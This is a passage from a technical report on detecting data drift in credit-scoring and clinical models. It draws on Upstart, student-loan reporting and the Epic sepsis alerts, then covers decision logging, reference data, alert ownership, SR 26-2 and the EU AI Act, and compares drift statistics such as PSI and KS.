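The next day, Upstart's shares opened 14.8% lower and closed 9.7% lower. On April 7, 2026, an investor filed a securities lawsuit on behalf of people who had bought shares between May 14 and November 4, 2025. Dunn's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that Model 22, which Upstart launched in early May, frequently overreacted to bad economic signals, and that executives misled investors by praising its accuracy without disclosing these overreactions.

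Much of the case depends on timing. On August 5, more than a third of the way through the quarter, Upstart raised its 2025 fee revenue forecast from $920 million to $990 million, citing Model 22. In November it cut the forecast to $946 million. The complaint also quotes Gu's remark that "we were knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative earlier in the quarter, and lists share sales by executives.

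These are allegations, and no court seems to have ruled on them by early December 2026. The remark shows that managers accepted the model's conservative output at some point during the quarter, but not what they knew on August 5, when the index had only recently started to rise. A separate group of lawsuits from 2022, tracked by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, also concerned Upstart's conversion rate.

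Upstart's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives fee revenue for the year as $950 million, above the original plan but 4% below the August forecast. The conversion rate is harder to follow because Upstart changed its definition and calculation in the fourth-quarter results and restated earlier periods to match. The rates of 23.9% and 20.6% discussed in November 2025 therefore can't be compared with rates published since. An analyst who joined the old and new series could mistake a change of definition for a change in lending.

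Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) lists the quarters whose personal loans, excluding the smallest ones, were likely as of June 30, 2026 to earn less than their target. These were the four quarters from spring 2023 to early 2024 and the last quarter of 2024. None were in 2025, so the loans made during the cautious months were not expected to fall short. This does not show whether the caution was justified, because a lender that refuses too many people also tends to be left with good loans.

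Upstart's lending recovered, with originations in the second quarter of 2026 up 50% from a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*, reports that daily loan volume was 9% lower in October 2026 than in September. By then the company had cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and Gu, now chief executive, cited economic pressure, according to FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). A monthly fall in volume could come from a stricter model, fewer applicants or costlier funding, so it does not show whether the new calibration works.

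### Student loan delinquencies return to credit reports

At Upstart, the repayment records were presumably correct but hard to interpret. When student loan delinquencies reappeared on US credit reports in early 2025, by contrast, the records themselves changed. Federal borrowers had owed payments again since October 2023, but the government delayed reporting for a year, and once that delay ended, a loan still had to be about 90 days overdue before it appeared as delinquent.

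The new entries moved first, and credit scores followed as soon as the bureaus added them. FICO's average fall of 69 points for the people affected conceals large differences. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025) that 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers had lost more than 100 points in the first quarter, and over a million of them at least 150. (It uses a score from the credit bureau Equifax, so its figures and FICO's aren't directly comparable.)

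Lenders had some warning, because in March 2025 the New York Fed estimated in *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* that more than nine million borrowers would see their scores fall significantly in the first half of the year. A lender that used credit scores as an input could have prepared by counting how many of its applicants had federal student loans, but it could not have known which of them were behind on payments, because that was the missing information.

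The evidence on access to credit is mostly indirect. According to the New York Fed, about 2.4 million of the newly delinquent borrowers had previously had scores above 620, high enough to qualify for many car loans, credit cards and mortgages. These borrowers could have lost access to credit or faced higher prices, but the figure does not measure how many were refused, because many will not have applied and lenders look at more than the score.

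How much of the fall reflected new risk depends on when each borrower got into difficulty. A credit report can show the same entry for someone who had paid nothing since October 2023 and someone who stopped paying after losing a job in late 2024. Some of the risk was probably new even among borrowers who had long been behind, because the government resumed collecting defaulted loans in May 2025, which can leave borrowers with less money for other debts.

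Newly visible risk likely explains a good part of the change, because so many delinquencies appeared within a few months after reporting restarted. The published averages don't show how much it explains, but researchers could estimate this by checking whether these borrowers had already begun to miss payments on credit cards and car loans before their student loans appeared as overdue.

The reporting change also altered the default rate among people with a given score. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 650, and 50 of them have hidden student loan delinquencies. If those 50 default at a rate of 30% and the others at 5%, the group's default rate is 6.25%. Once the delinquencies appear, the 50 drop to lower scores, and the people still at 650 default at a rate of 5%. A model trained on the earlier data would overestimate their risk, even though nothing about them or their records had changed.

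The part of the shift that came from reporting counts as a data fault, but unlike the marketing enquiries in the earlier example, the new entries made the records more accurate. A lender that removed them to restore its old approval rate would discard useful information.

### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Many US hospitals used a model from Epic Systems, a medical records software company, to decide when to alert a nurse or doctor to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model computed a risk score from each patient's records and raised an alert when the score exceeded a chosen threshold. When Covid-19 arrived, hospitals postponed planned operations and filled beds with people who had fevers and trouble breathing.

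*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that total daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 ≈ 2.2).

The loss of low-risk patients can explain only part of the rise in alerts per patient. If the patients who stayed away would never have triggered an alert, their absence would raise alerts per patient by about 54% and leave the total unchanged. The 43% rise in the total must have come from the patients who were there, either because more of them had high scores or because each triggered more alerts.

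Hospital staff knew the patient mix had changed because they had cancelled the operations themselves. The number of alerts rose soon afterwards, but staff could not tell from that number how many alerts were correct. Severe Covid-19 can cause sepsis, so some of the additional alerts may have identified patients who needed urgent care.

The University of Michigan's hospital switched its model off in April 2020. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the hospital's clinical AI committee, attribute the spurious alerts to changes in the patients. They say that the pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. In this report's terms, they describe both an input shift, because more patients had fevers, and concept drift, because a fever was now weaker evidence of a bacterial infection.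 Their short letter gives no figures for how many of Michigan's alerts were false.

The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), a separate study of Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Switching it off therefore probably did less harm than switching off an accurate model would have. A monitor that used 2019 as its reference period would have detected the jump in alerts in 2020 but treated the earlier poor performance as normal.

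## What to record, what to compare it with and who must act

Outsiders could not work out how much of Upstart's lower conversion rate came from its model, because they had only totals. A lender can answer that kind of question about itself if it keeps the details of every decision. It has to save them when it makes each decision, because credit files and software change, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the model's inputs months later.

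### The record of each decision

The table shows the record for one of the invented lender's applicants, who earns $62,000 and applied while the payroll data feed was down.

| Field | Example | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application number, time, marketing channel | 48213, 3 March 14:05 UTC, comparison website | Which outcome belongs to this decision? Did a shift come from one channel? |
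| Raw inputs | Form: employed, $62,000. Payroll feed: no reply | What did the applicant and the outside sources report? |
| Inputs as the model received them | Employed: no. Income: 0 | Did the lender's own software alter the facts? |
| Missing-value flags | Payroll data missing | Is a zero a real zero? |
| Data-source versions | Bureau file of 2 March, payroll feed 4.1 | Did the shift start with a new release or with old data? |
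| Model version | 7.2 | Would the previous model have scored this person differently? |
| Score | 14% | How close was the applicant to the cut-off? |
| Cut-off | 10% | Did the score change, or the lender's policy? |
| Decision under the cut-off | Decline | How many decisions did the shift change? |
| Manual override | None | Did staff offset the shift or add to it? |
| Price | No offer | Did higher prices put applicants off? |
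| Take-up | No offer | Did lending fall because of refusals or because applicants said no? |
| Outcome | Unknown, no loan | Was the predicted probability right? |

The lender needs to record both the application form and the inputs the model received. Here the form contains a salary but the model received a zero, which suggests a fault in the lender's own systems. If the lender had kept only the model's inputs, this applicant would appear to be unemployed.

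Monitoring software may save only the raw data or only the converted inputs the model uses. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial service that saves a hosted model's inputs and outputs but nothing in between. Customers can therefore use it without changing their code. But a lender that converts its forms into model inputs before calling the service has to log the forms itself. If the conversion happens inside the hosted model, the service saves the raw data but not the converted inputs.

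The same service can match predictions with outcomes that arrive later. The customer attaches an identifier to each request, then supplies the outcome under the same identifier.

Each empty outcome field needs a recorded reason. Of the 10,000 applications in the month after the layoffs, the lender declined 4,850, and another 1,648 applicants turned down their offers. The remaining 3,502 became loans, and it can take up to a year to find out whether a borrower defaults. If the lender's software counts every blank as a repaid loan, the default rate will look far too low.

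Overrides matter most at lenders with human reviewers. Suppose reviewers respond to the same layoffs by approving 300 people whom the model would have declined, having approved none before. The final approval rate then falls from 56.5% to 54.5%, while the rate under the cut-off alone falls to 51.5%. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people work with a system, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to it and oversee it.

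An organisation that scores millions of payments a day may not want to keep every record. To track an average, it needs only a count and a sum for each hour, which it can add up over any period. Medians and histograms require approximation. According to Nigenda and colleagues, a good summary with error ε needs storage proportional to 1/ε, whereas a random sample needs storage proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 units against 10,000. But an organisation that keeps only summaries cannot rescore past payments with an older model or with corrected inputs. The invented lender receives so few applications that it should keep them all.

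The lender should keep a dated list of events that are not tied to a single application, such as marketing campaigns, price changes and new bureau formats. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a campaign aimed at older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data pipeline, and engineers cannot tell which from the visit figures alone. The survey also found that engineers often leave their monitoring rules in chat threads and personal notes, where the next team will not find them. The lender should also record its own definitions, with dates, because they can change, as Upstart's definition of its conversion rate did.

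### Choosing the reference data

Whether an input seems to have shifted depends on the data the lender compares it with. Suppose that, instead of jumping after the sudden layoffs, the share of applicants without a job rises by half a percentage point a month, from 20% in the reference month to 29% after 18 months. Suppose also that the model was trained on loans like those the lender approved in the reference month, when only 300 of the 5,650 approved applicants had no job.

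| Reference data | Share without a job | Difference in month 18, in points | Difference if nothing had changed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5.3% | +23.7 | +14.7 |
| Reference month | 20.0% | +9.0 | 0 |
| Same month last year | 23.0% | +6.0 | 0 |
| Previous three months | 28.0% | +1.0 | 0 |

Comparing production inputs with the training data would set off an alarm on the first day, because the training data contain only people who got loans and production includes everyone who applies. This difference matters for accuracy, but it comes from how the lender built the model. If the same alarm returns every month, staff will learn to ignore it. The lender should investigate the difference once, before launch, and then measure changes from that point.

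**A validated early period.** The first months of use make a better baseline because they include all applicants. But the lender needs a year to find out whether the model's early predictions were right, so the baseline is provisional until then. Any fault present from the start also becomes part of the baseline. If the payroll feed had been broken since launch, repairing it would trigger the alarm.

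Comparing current inputs with those from the same month last year removes seasonal patterns, such as extra applications before Christmas, but it fails if last year was unusual. A hospital that compared April 2021 with April 2020 would have flagged the return of its usual patients as a shift.

A **rolling window** compares the current month with the previous three, which are always about one point behind. An alarm set at three points would therefore never go off, however long the rise continued. The same alarm would go off in month seven if the lender used the fixed reference month instead. A rolling window does catch a sudden change, such as a wave of layoffs, but three months later it would consist entirely of post-layoff applicants, and the alarm would stop even if nobody had dealt with the cause.

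The invented lender uses the reference month to detect accumulated drift and the previous three months to detect sudden changes. For inputs with a strong seasonal pattern, it also uses the same month of the previous year. It saves each set of reference data with a date and version. It doesn't adopt new reference data just because the old set keeps producing alarms, since that would mean treating an unexplained shift as normal.

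### Window length, segments and channels

The current data also need a window. A shorter window can reveal a shift sooner, but its results are noisier. The invented lender receives about 330 applications a day. By chance alone, its approval rate typically varies by about 2.7 points from day to day, one point from week to week and half a point from month to month. A five-point drop is therefore hard to distinguish from noise on a single day but obvious after a week. If different people apply on Saturdays, using whole weeks also avoids mistaking a weekend for a shift.

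A month is too long to wait to check for data faults. Suppose payroll data are normally missing for 1% of applicants, and one day they are missing for 60%. The jump is obvious in the daily figures, but the monthly figure rises only to about 3%, and the lender will have sent out that day's refusals long before anyone sees it.

Overall figures can also hide a fault in one channel. If payroll data go missing for 40% of applicants from the comparison website, which supplies a tenth of all applications, the overall share of applications with missing data rises by only four percentage points. Leest and colleagues' survey describes this as a common difficulty, because failures often affect a small part of the inputs. Marketing campaigns also complicate overall figures because they deliberately change the mix of applicants. Comparing each channel with its own past distinguishes an increase in website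 applicants from a change in who those applicants are.

Smaller groups need longer windows. With 1,000 website applications a month and an approval rate of 30%, chance typically moves the channel's monthly approval rate by about 1.4 points and its weekly rate by about three. Every added segment also brings more false alarms. Twenty inputs in ten segments make 200 comparisons, so if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the lender should expect two per round. It is better to choose segments where an alarm would change what the lender does, such as prompting it to contact a website's operator.

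### From data checks to defaults

The first layer of monitoring is data checks. The lender counts missing values, looks for impossible values, such as a negative income, and measures freshness (how old the bureau and payroll data are). These checks work with only a few applications. About 14 arrive in an average hour, and if payroll data are normally missing for 1% of applicants, five missing in one hour would almost never happen by chance. In an example from Nigenda and colleagues, an operator traces an alarm about the number of columns to an upstream service that has stopped encoding one of the inputs properly.

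Data checks cannot catch values that are wrong but plausible. The marketing enquiries in the earlier example were fresh, complete and within range, for example. So the lender also compares the distribution of each input with the reference data, using tests and thresholds that suit the number of applications.

The next thing to record is the model's scores. Their distribution shows the combined effect of all the inputs, weighted by how much the model relies on each. The lender should track both the average and the spread, because the spread can change while the average stays the same, as the earlier examples showed.

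The lender also records the share of applicants who score near its cut-off. In the points example, about 13% of applicants score within ten points of a 640 cut-off, but only about 2.5% score within ten points of a 540 cut-off. If the share rises, a further shift or a small error in one input would change more decisions than before. The share can rise before any decision changes, so it can serve as an early warning.

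Approval rates measure the decisions themselves. The lender calculates them by segment and channel, both under the cut-off alone and after any overrides, and tracks take-up separately.

Outcomes come last. The lender groups loans by the month it made them and compares groups at the same age, for example January's and March's loans, each after six months. Pooling all outstanding loans would hide problems at a growing lender, because many of its loans are too new to have defaulted. Missed first payments give some indication of outcomes within weeks.

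### Owners and deadlines

Alarms are useless if nobody has to respond to them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and concluded that the proposed systems rarely connect monitoring signals with the people accountable for acting on them. The boundaries of this literature are unclear, and the reviewers' agreement on which full texts to include was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is still plausible, because a prototype has no staff who could be assigned to respond.

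This is a possible schedule for the invented lender.

| What the lender checks | How often | Compared with | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, ranges, freshness | Hourly | Fixed limits | On-call data engineer | 2 hours |
| Input distributions | Weekly, monthly by channel | Reference month and previous three months | Monitoring analyst | 3 working days |
| Average and spread of scores | Weekly | Reference month and previous three months | Monitoring analyst | 2 working days |
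| Share with predicted risk between 8% and 12% | Weekly | Reference month | Credit risk manager | 2 working days |
| Approval rate | Daily, over the last seven days | Reference month and previous three months | Credit risk manager | 1 working day |
| Price and take-up | Monthly | Same month last year | Head of lending | 5 working days |
| Missed payments and defaults | Monthly | Predictions, and older loans at the same age | Independent model validator | 10 working days |

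By the deadline, the owner must write down what they found and what they decided, even if the decision is to wait. If they miss the deadline, the alarm goes to the chief risk officer.

The deadlines are short where delay harms applicants. In the payroll example, the lender wrongly turned away 500 people in a month, or about 17 a day. The deadlines for responding to shifts in input distributions are longer because many of these shifts barely affect decisions. If staff had to respond to every one out of hours, they would soon develop the alert fatigue that Leest and colleagues' survey lists among the main problems in practice.

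Owners also need the authority to act. The on-call engineer should be able to pause automatic refusals without first finding a manager. But the head of lending shouldn't decide alone whether a fall in approvals is justified, because that person is probably judged on how much the company lends.

### US guidance

US supervisors leave most of these choices to the lender. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. Under the new guidance, how often a lender monitors for changes in products, clients or markets depends on the nature of the model, the availability of new data and the model's importance to the business. The supervisors also consider it sound practice to name the individuals responsible for monitoring and to deal with conflicts of interest between teams.

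The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The invented lender, which makes about $30 million of loans a month, would use it mainly as a description of good practice.

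The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance and thereby withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 covers conventional scoring models but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", its new term for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the principles of the April guidance still cover other models. It suggests matching metrics and thresholds to the possible consequences of a failure but creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework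 for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

A lender could easily need both documents. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to a conventional scoring model, SR 26-2 covers only the scoring model. An update to the language model could change the recorded incomes, so its version belongs in the record of each decision.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. Among other uses, it classes AI systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

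The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of these logs, which include identifying risks and substantial modifications and supporting later monitoring. The Act does not list the fields a credit model should log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs, changes by users and breaches of performance targets.

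Providers must also have a plan for post-market monitoring. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to watch for input shift. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

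Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This is too short for monitoring a loan model, because the invented lender needs twelve months to see a loan's outcome. To compare outcomes across two years of loans, it must keep the oldest records for at least 36 months, until the outcomes of the newest loans are known. It has to plan this longer storage within the limits of data protection law.

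Banks and other regulated financial institutions fulfil the deployer's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, and they keep the logs with the documents that law already requires. As providers, they can build the monitoring plan into their existing systems if this gives equivalent protection.

The logging and deployer duties for credit models were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for high-risk uses of this kind. Article 72, which covers post-market monitoring, is not among the postponed provisions listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet,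 because the rules that classify credit models as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

Models already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A lender that rebuilds an old model in response to drift should therefore check whether the new version comes under the Act.

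Neither SR 26-2 nor the AI Act prescribes a drift statistic, an alarm threshold, a reference period or a fixed interval between checks. SR 26-2 mentions performance thresholds, but each bank sets its own. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for credit models take effect.

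## Choosing drift tests and setting alarm thresholds

A drift statistic measures how far the inputs have moved from the reference data, and the alarm threshold is the value at which someone has to investigate. The four commonly used statistics are sensitive to different kinds of shift.

### Four measures of a shift

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual choice in credit scoring. The lender sorts applicants into bins, such as income bands, and compares each bin's share in the reference data, p, with its share in production, q:

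- PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The PSI is zero if no share has changed, and it has no upper limit. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes it as a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence, so swapping the two data sets gives the same result. In the month after the layoffs, the shares of the invented lender's three segments moved from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 35% and 25%. The three terms are 0.022, 0.008 and 0.011, so the PSI is 0.041.

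The order of the bins doesn't matter, so the PSI also works for categories such as marketing channels. It misses movement inside a bin, which is one reason du Pisanie and colleagues recommend testing the ungrouped values as well. Empty bins are a bigger problem because they make the PSI infinite. In simulations with automatically chosen bins, *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* obtained a finite PSI in only 4 of 1,800 comparisons. To fix this, the paper adds a tiny amount to both shares inside the logarithm. Suppose a comparison website goes from supplying no applications to 10% of them. The adjusted index is then about 0.77 if the two months contain 20,000 applications in total, but 0.54 if they contain 2,000. This dependence on sample size is another reason to report a new category separately.

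The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value x, the lender calculates the share of cases at or below x in each data set, F_P(x) and F_Q(x), and takes the largest gap:

- D = max |F_Q(x) − F_P(x)|

For the model's scores, D is the largest change in the approval rate that the shift could cause at any cut-off. In the earlier example, where every score fell by 10 points, D is 0.066. The approval rate fell by 6.6 percentage points at a cut-off of 640 but by 1.4 percentage points at 540, so D greatly overstates the effect on a lender with the lower cut-off.

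The KS test requires values with a natural order, so it is hard to use for an input like application method (branch, online, phone or marketing call). It is also less sensitive to changes among extreme values. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends the related Anderson-Darling test for detecting these changes.

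When the lender applies the PSI or the KS test to one input at a time, it can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose high earners used to be mostly people with long service, and are now mostly people in new jobs. The distributions of income and job tenure could both stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs together, using a kernel k, a function that is close to 1 for two similar cases and close to 0 for two very different ones:

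- MMD² = average k between two reference cases + average k between two production cases − 2 × average k between one case of each kind

If nothing has shifted, cases from different data sets are on average as similar as cases from the same one, and the result is about zero. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), where h determines how close two cases must be to count as similar. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the lender shuffles the labels "reference" and "production" many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The main weakness of MMD is that it depends on how distance is measured. If income is in dollars and enquiries are a count from 0 to 10, income accounts for most of the distance and MMD will barely change when enquiries shift, so the lender should first put the inputs on a common scale.

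The classifier test, also called adversarial validation, turns the comparison into a prediction problem:

1. Label the reference cases 0 and the production cases 1.
2. Train a classifier on part of the combined data to tell them apart.
3. Apply it to the remaining cases and calculate the AUC, the probability that it gives a random production case a higher value than a random reference case.
4. Compare the AUC with 0.5, the result of guessing.

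This test can detect changed combinations of inputs, and the inputs the classifier relies on suggest which ones to investigate. The changes it misses depend on the classifier. For example, a simple logistic regression on a single score cannot detect that the scores have spread out around the same average, because it can only rank cases from low to high. Before running the test, the lender should remove dates and application numbers, since these separate the two data sets perfectly.

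### Shift size and decisions

The invented lender also records whether people apply by phone or by computer, but its model doesn't use this. Suppose the split moves from 50/50 to 75/25 and nothing else changes. The table compares this change with the shift in segments after the layoffs. The KS distance uses the segments in order of income, and MMD² uses a kernel that is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise.

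| Measure | Layoffs | Device |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.041 | 0.275 |
| KS distance | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| MMD² | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Best possible AUC | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Change in approval rate | −5.0 points | 0 |

All four measures are higher for the device shift, which changes no decisions, than for the layoffs, which cost 500 approvals a month. This is because none of them takes the model into account. The lender should therefore put the change in the approval rate next to every drift statistic, and deal with alarms in that order. (Whether a shift makes the predictions less accurate is a separate question.)

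### The 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds

Most users interpret the PSI with a rule of thumb from a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 means the population is similar enough, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean the lender needs a new model. By this rule, the hypothetical lender can ignore the layoffs but may have to replace its model because more people apply by phone. Versions of the rule also differ, and *Metric Hub* puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

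Decisions can change substantially before the PSI reaches these thresholds. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence that the PSI estimates is the square of the difference between their means in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 60 points, a PSI of 0.1 corresponds to a fall of about 19 points in the average score. At a cut-off of 640, that fall would reduce the approval rate from 56.6% to 44.1%. At a PSI of 0.25, the approval rate would be about 37%.

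Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, criticise the rule mainly because it ignores sample size. They simulated a score with ten equally common categories. With no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 borrowers and in 0.9% of samples of 100. With a real shift whose true PSI was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but almost never in samples of 500. They also count the result with a real shift as a failure, which seems a little unfair because a threshold of 0.25 is supposed to let a shift of 0.1 pass.

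Their data from a large South African financial company provide a better argument. In a portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, two of the 20 risk categories contained 150 and 170 borrowers, though 500 were expected in each. The PSI was 0.106, barely high enough to call for an investigation.

PSI depends on sample size even when there is no shift. In that case, if the reference set is much larger than the production sample, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of production cases and B is the number of bins. The average PSI is then about (B − 1) / n. The table shows this for ten bins.

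| Production cases | Average PSI without a shift | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

If the reference set is only as large as the production sample, both values double. A PSI of 0.09 is therefore unremarkable for 100 applications but overwhelming evidence of a shift for 10,000. The approximation is rough for small samples, where the PSI varies more than the chi-square distribution predicts.

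### Statistical significance and size of effect

Significance tests calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has shifted. The difference needed for a small p-value shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data even a trivial shift raises an alarm. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects stability at the usual 5% level, although hardly any lender would consider the change important.

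Du Pisanie and colleagues propose two measures of a shift's size that don't depend on the number of cases. The overlap takes each category's share before and after the shift and adds up the smaller ones. It is 90% for the invented lender's segments after the layoffs, a figure the lender can explain to its board without mentioning p-values. The other measure is a weighted average of the changes, each divided by its standard deviation, and they suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The layoffs score 0.16, so this measure would have raised an alarm where the PSI did not. But the suggested threshold comes from a few simulated examples, and the device shift still scores higher (0.5) than the layoffs.

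Potgieter and colleagues test whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance, δ, rather than whether it has moved at all. Their statistic sums (q − p)² / p over the categories, and its thresholds depend on both the tolerance and the sample size. A lender can set δ according to how much a shift would change its approval rate. If no segment's share at the invented lender moves by more than two percentage points, the change in mix can alter the approval rate by at most 1.3 points, which happens when two points move between the segments with approval rates of 80% and 15%. With that tolerance and 10,000 applications, the threshold for the most serious alarm is about 0.006, and the statistic for the layoffs example is 0.041.

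The tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues recommend is less convincing, because it shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples it is 0.7 standard errors, or 0.15 percentage points per category for 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories. One portfolio of this size got a red rating although its most changed category had only grown from 5.0% to 5.7%. With this tolerance, the method is again too sensitive to tiny shifts, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. A fixed tolerance, chosen for business reasons, avoids this.

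### An experiment on false alarms

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) reported how often common detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The data were Adult Income, a public set of US census records with 14 inputs and about 30,000 usable cases. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors compared a random batch from this data with the reference set, so every alarm was false. In a second test, Singh gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years over ten days. The five detectors were the PSI with a threshold of 0.2, KS, MMD, a classifier test with an AUC threshold of 0.6, and least-squares density difference (LSDD), another method that compares all inputs at once. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

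| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200 and that KS is a reliable default. The chi-square calculation also suggests that PSI is less reliable for small batches, but the number of false alarms is surprisingly high. With 100 cases in ten evenly filled bins, the calculation gives one input about a 2% chance of exceeding a PSI of 0.2. Even if any of the 14 inputs could raise the alarm, this would mean about seven false-alarm days in 30. The calculation underestimates the false-alarm rate for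 small samples, but probably not by enough to explain 29 such days. Nearly empty bins are a more likely cause, because some census inputs, such as country of origin, have one very common value and many rare ones. The limit of 200 may therefore not apply to other data.

The low numbers for KS are just as puzzling. A single test at the 5% level should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests should raise at least one on about half the days. KS raised false alarms on an average of 0 to 0.4 days, depending on the batch size. Singh doesn't explain how the results for separate inputs were combined into one daily alarm. If several inputs had to drift at once, false alarms would be rare, but then a shift in age alone should not have triggered KS on 90% of drift days.

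The paper also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms. But its detailed tables show the same counts with and without the correction for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. The corrected level is also wrong, since 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036 and the paper gives 0.007, which would be right for seven inputs. MMD and LSDD test all inputs at once, so they needed no correction for 14 inputs. With only 100 shuffles of the labels, the MMD test also cannot precisely estimate a probability as small as 0.7%.

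MMD probably failed to detect people ageing by 20 years more because of its settings than because of the method itself. Singh lists no step that puts the inputs on a common scale, and one input, a census weight, runs into the hundreds of thousands, so it would mask a 20-year difference in age. The experiment is a good reason to test default settings before relying on them, but it is weak evidence for ranking the detectors.

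### Many inputs, tested every day

If a lender tests 50 stable inputs every day at the 5% level, it should expect 2.5 false alarms a day, or 75 in a 30-day month. With a Bonferroni correction, the lender tests each input at the 0.1% level, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. That is bearable, but it can still lead to false alarms on about 18 days a year. The correction also makes real shifts harder to detect.

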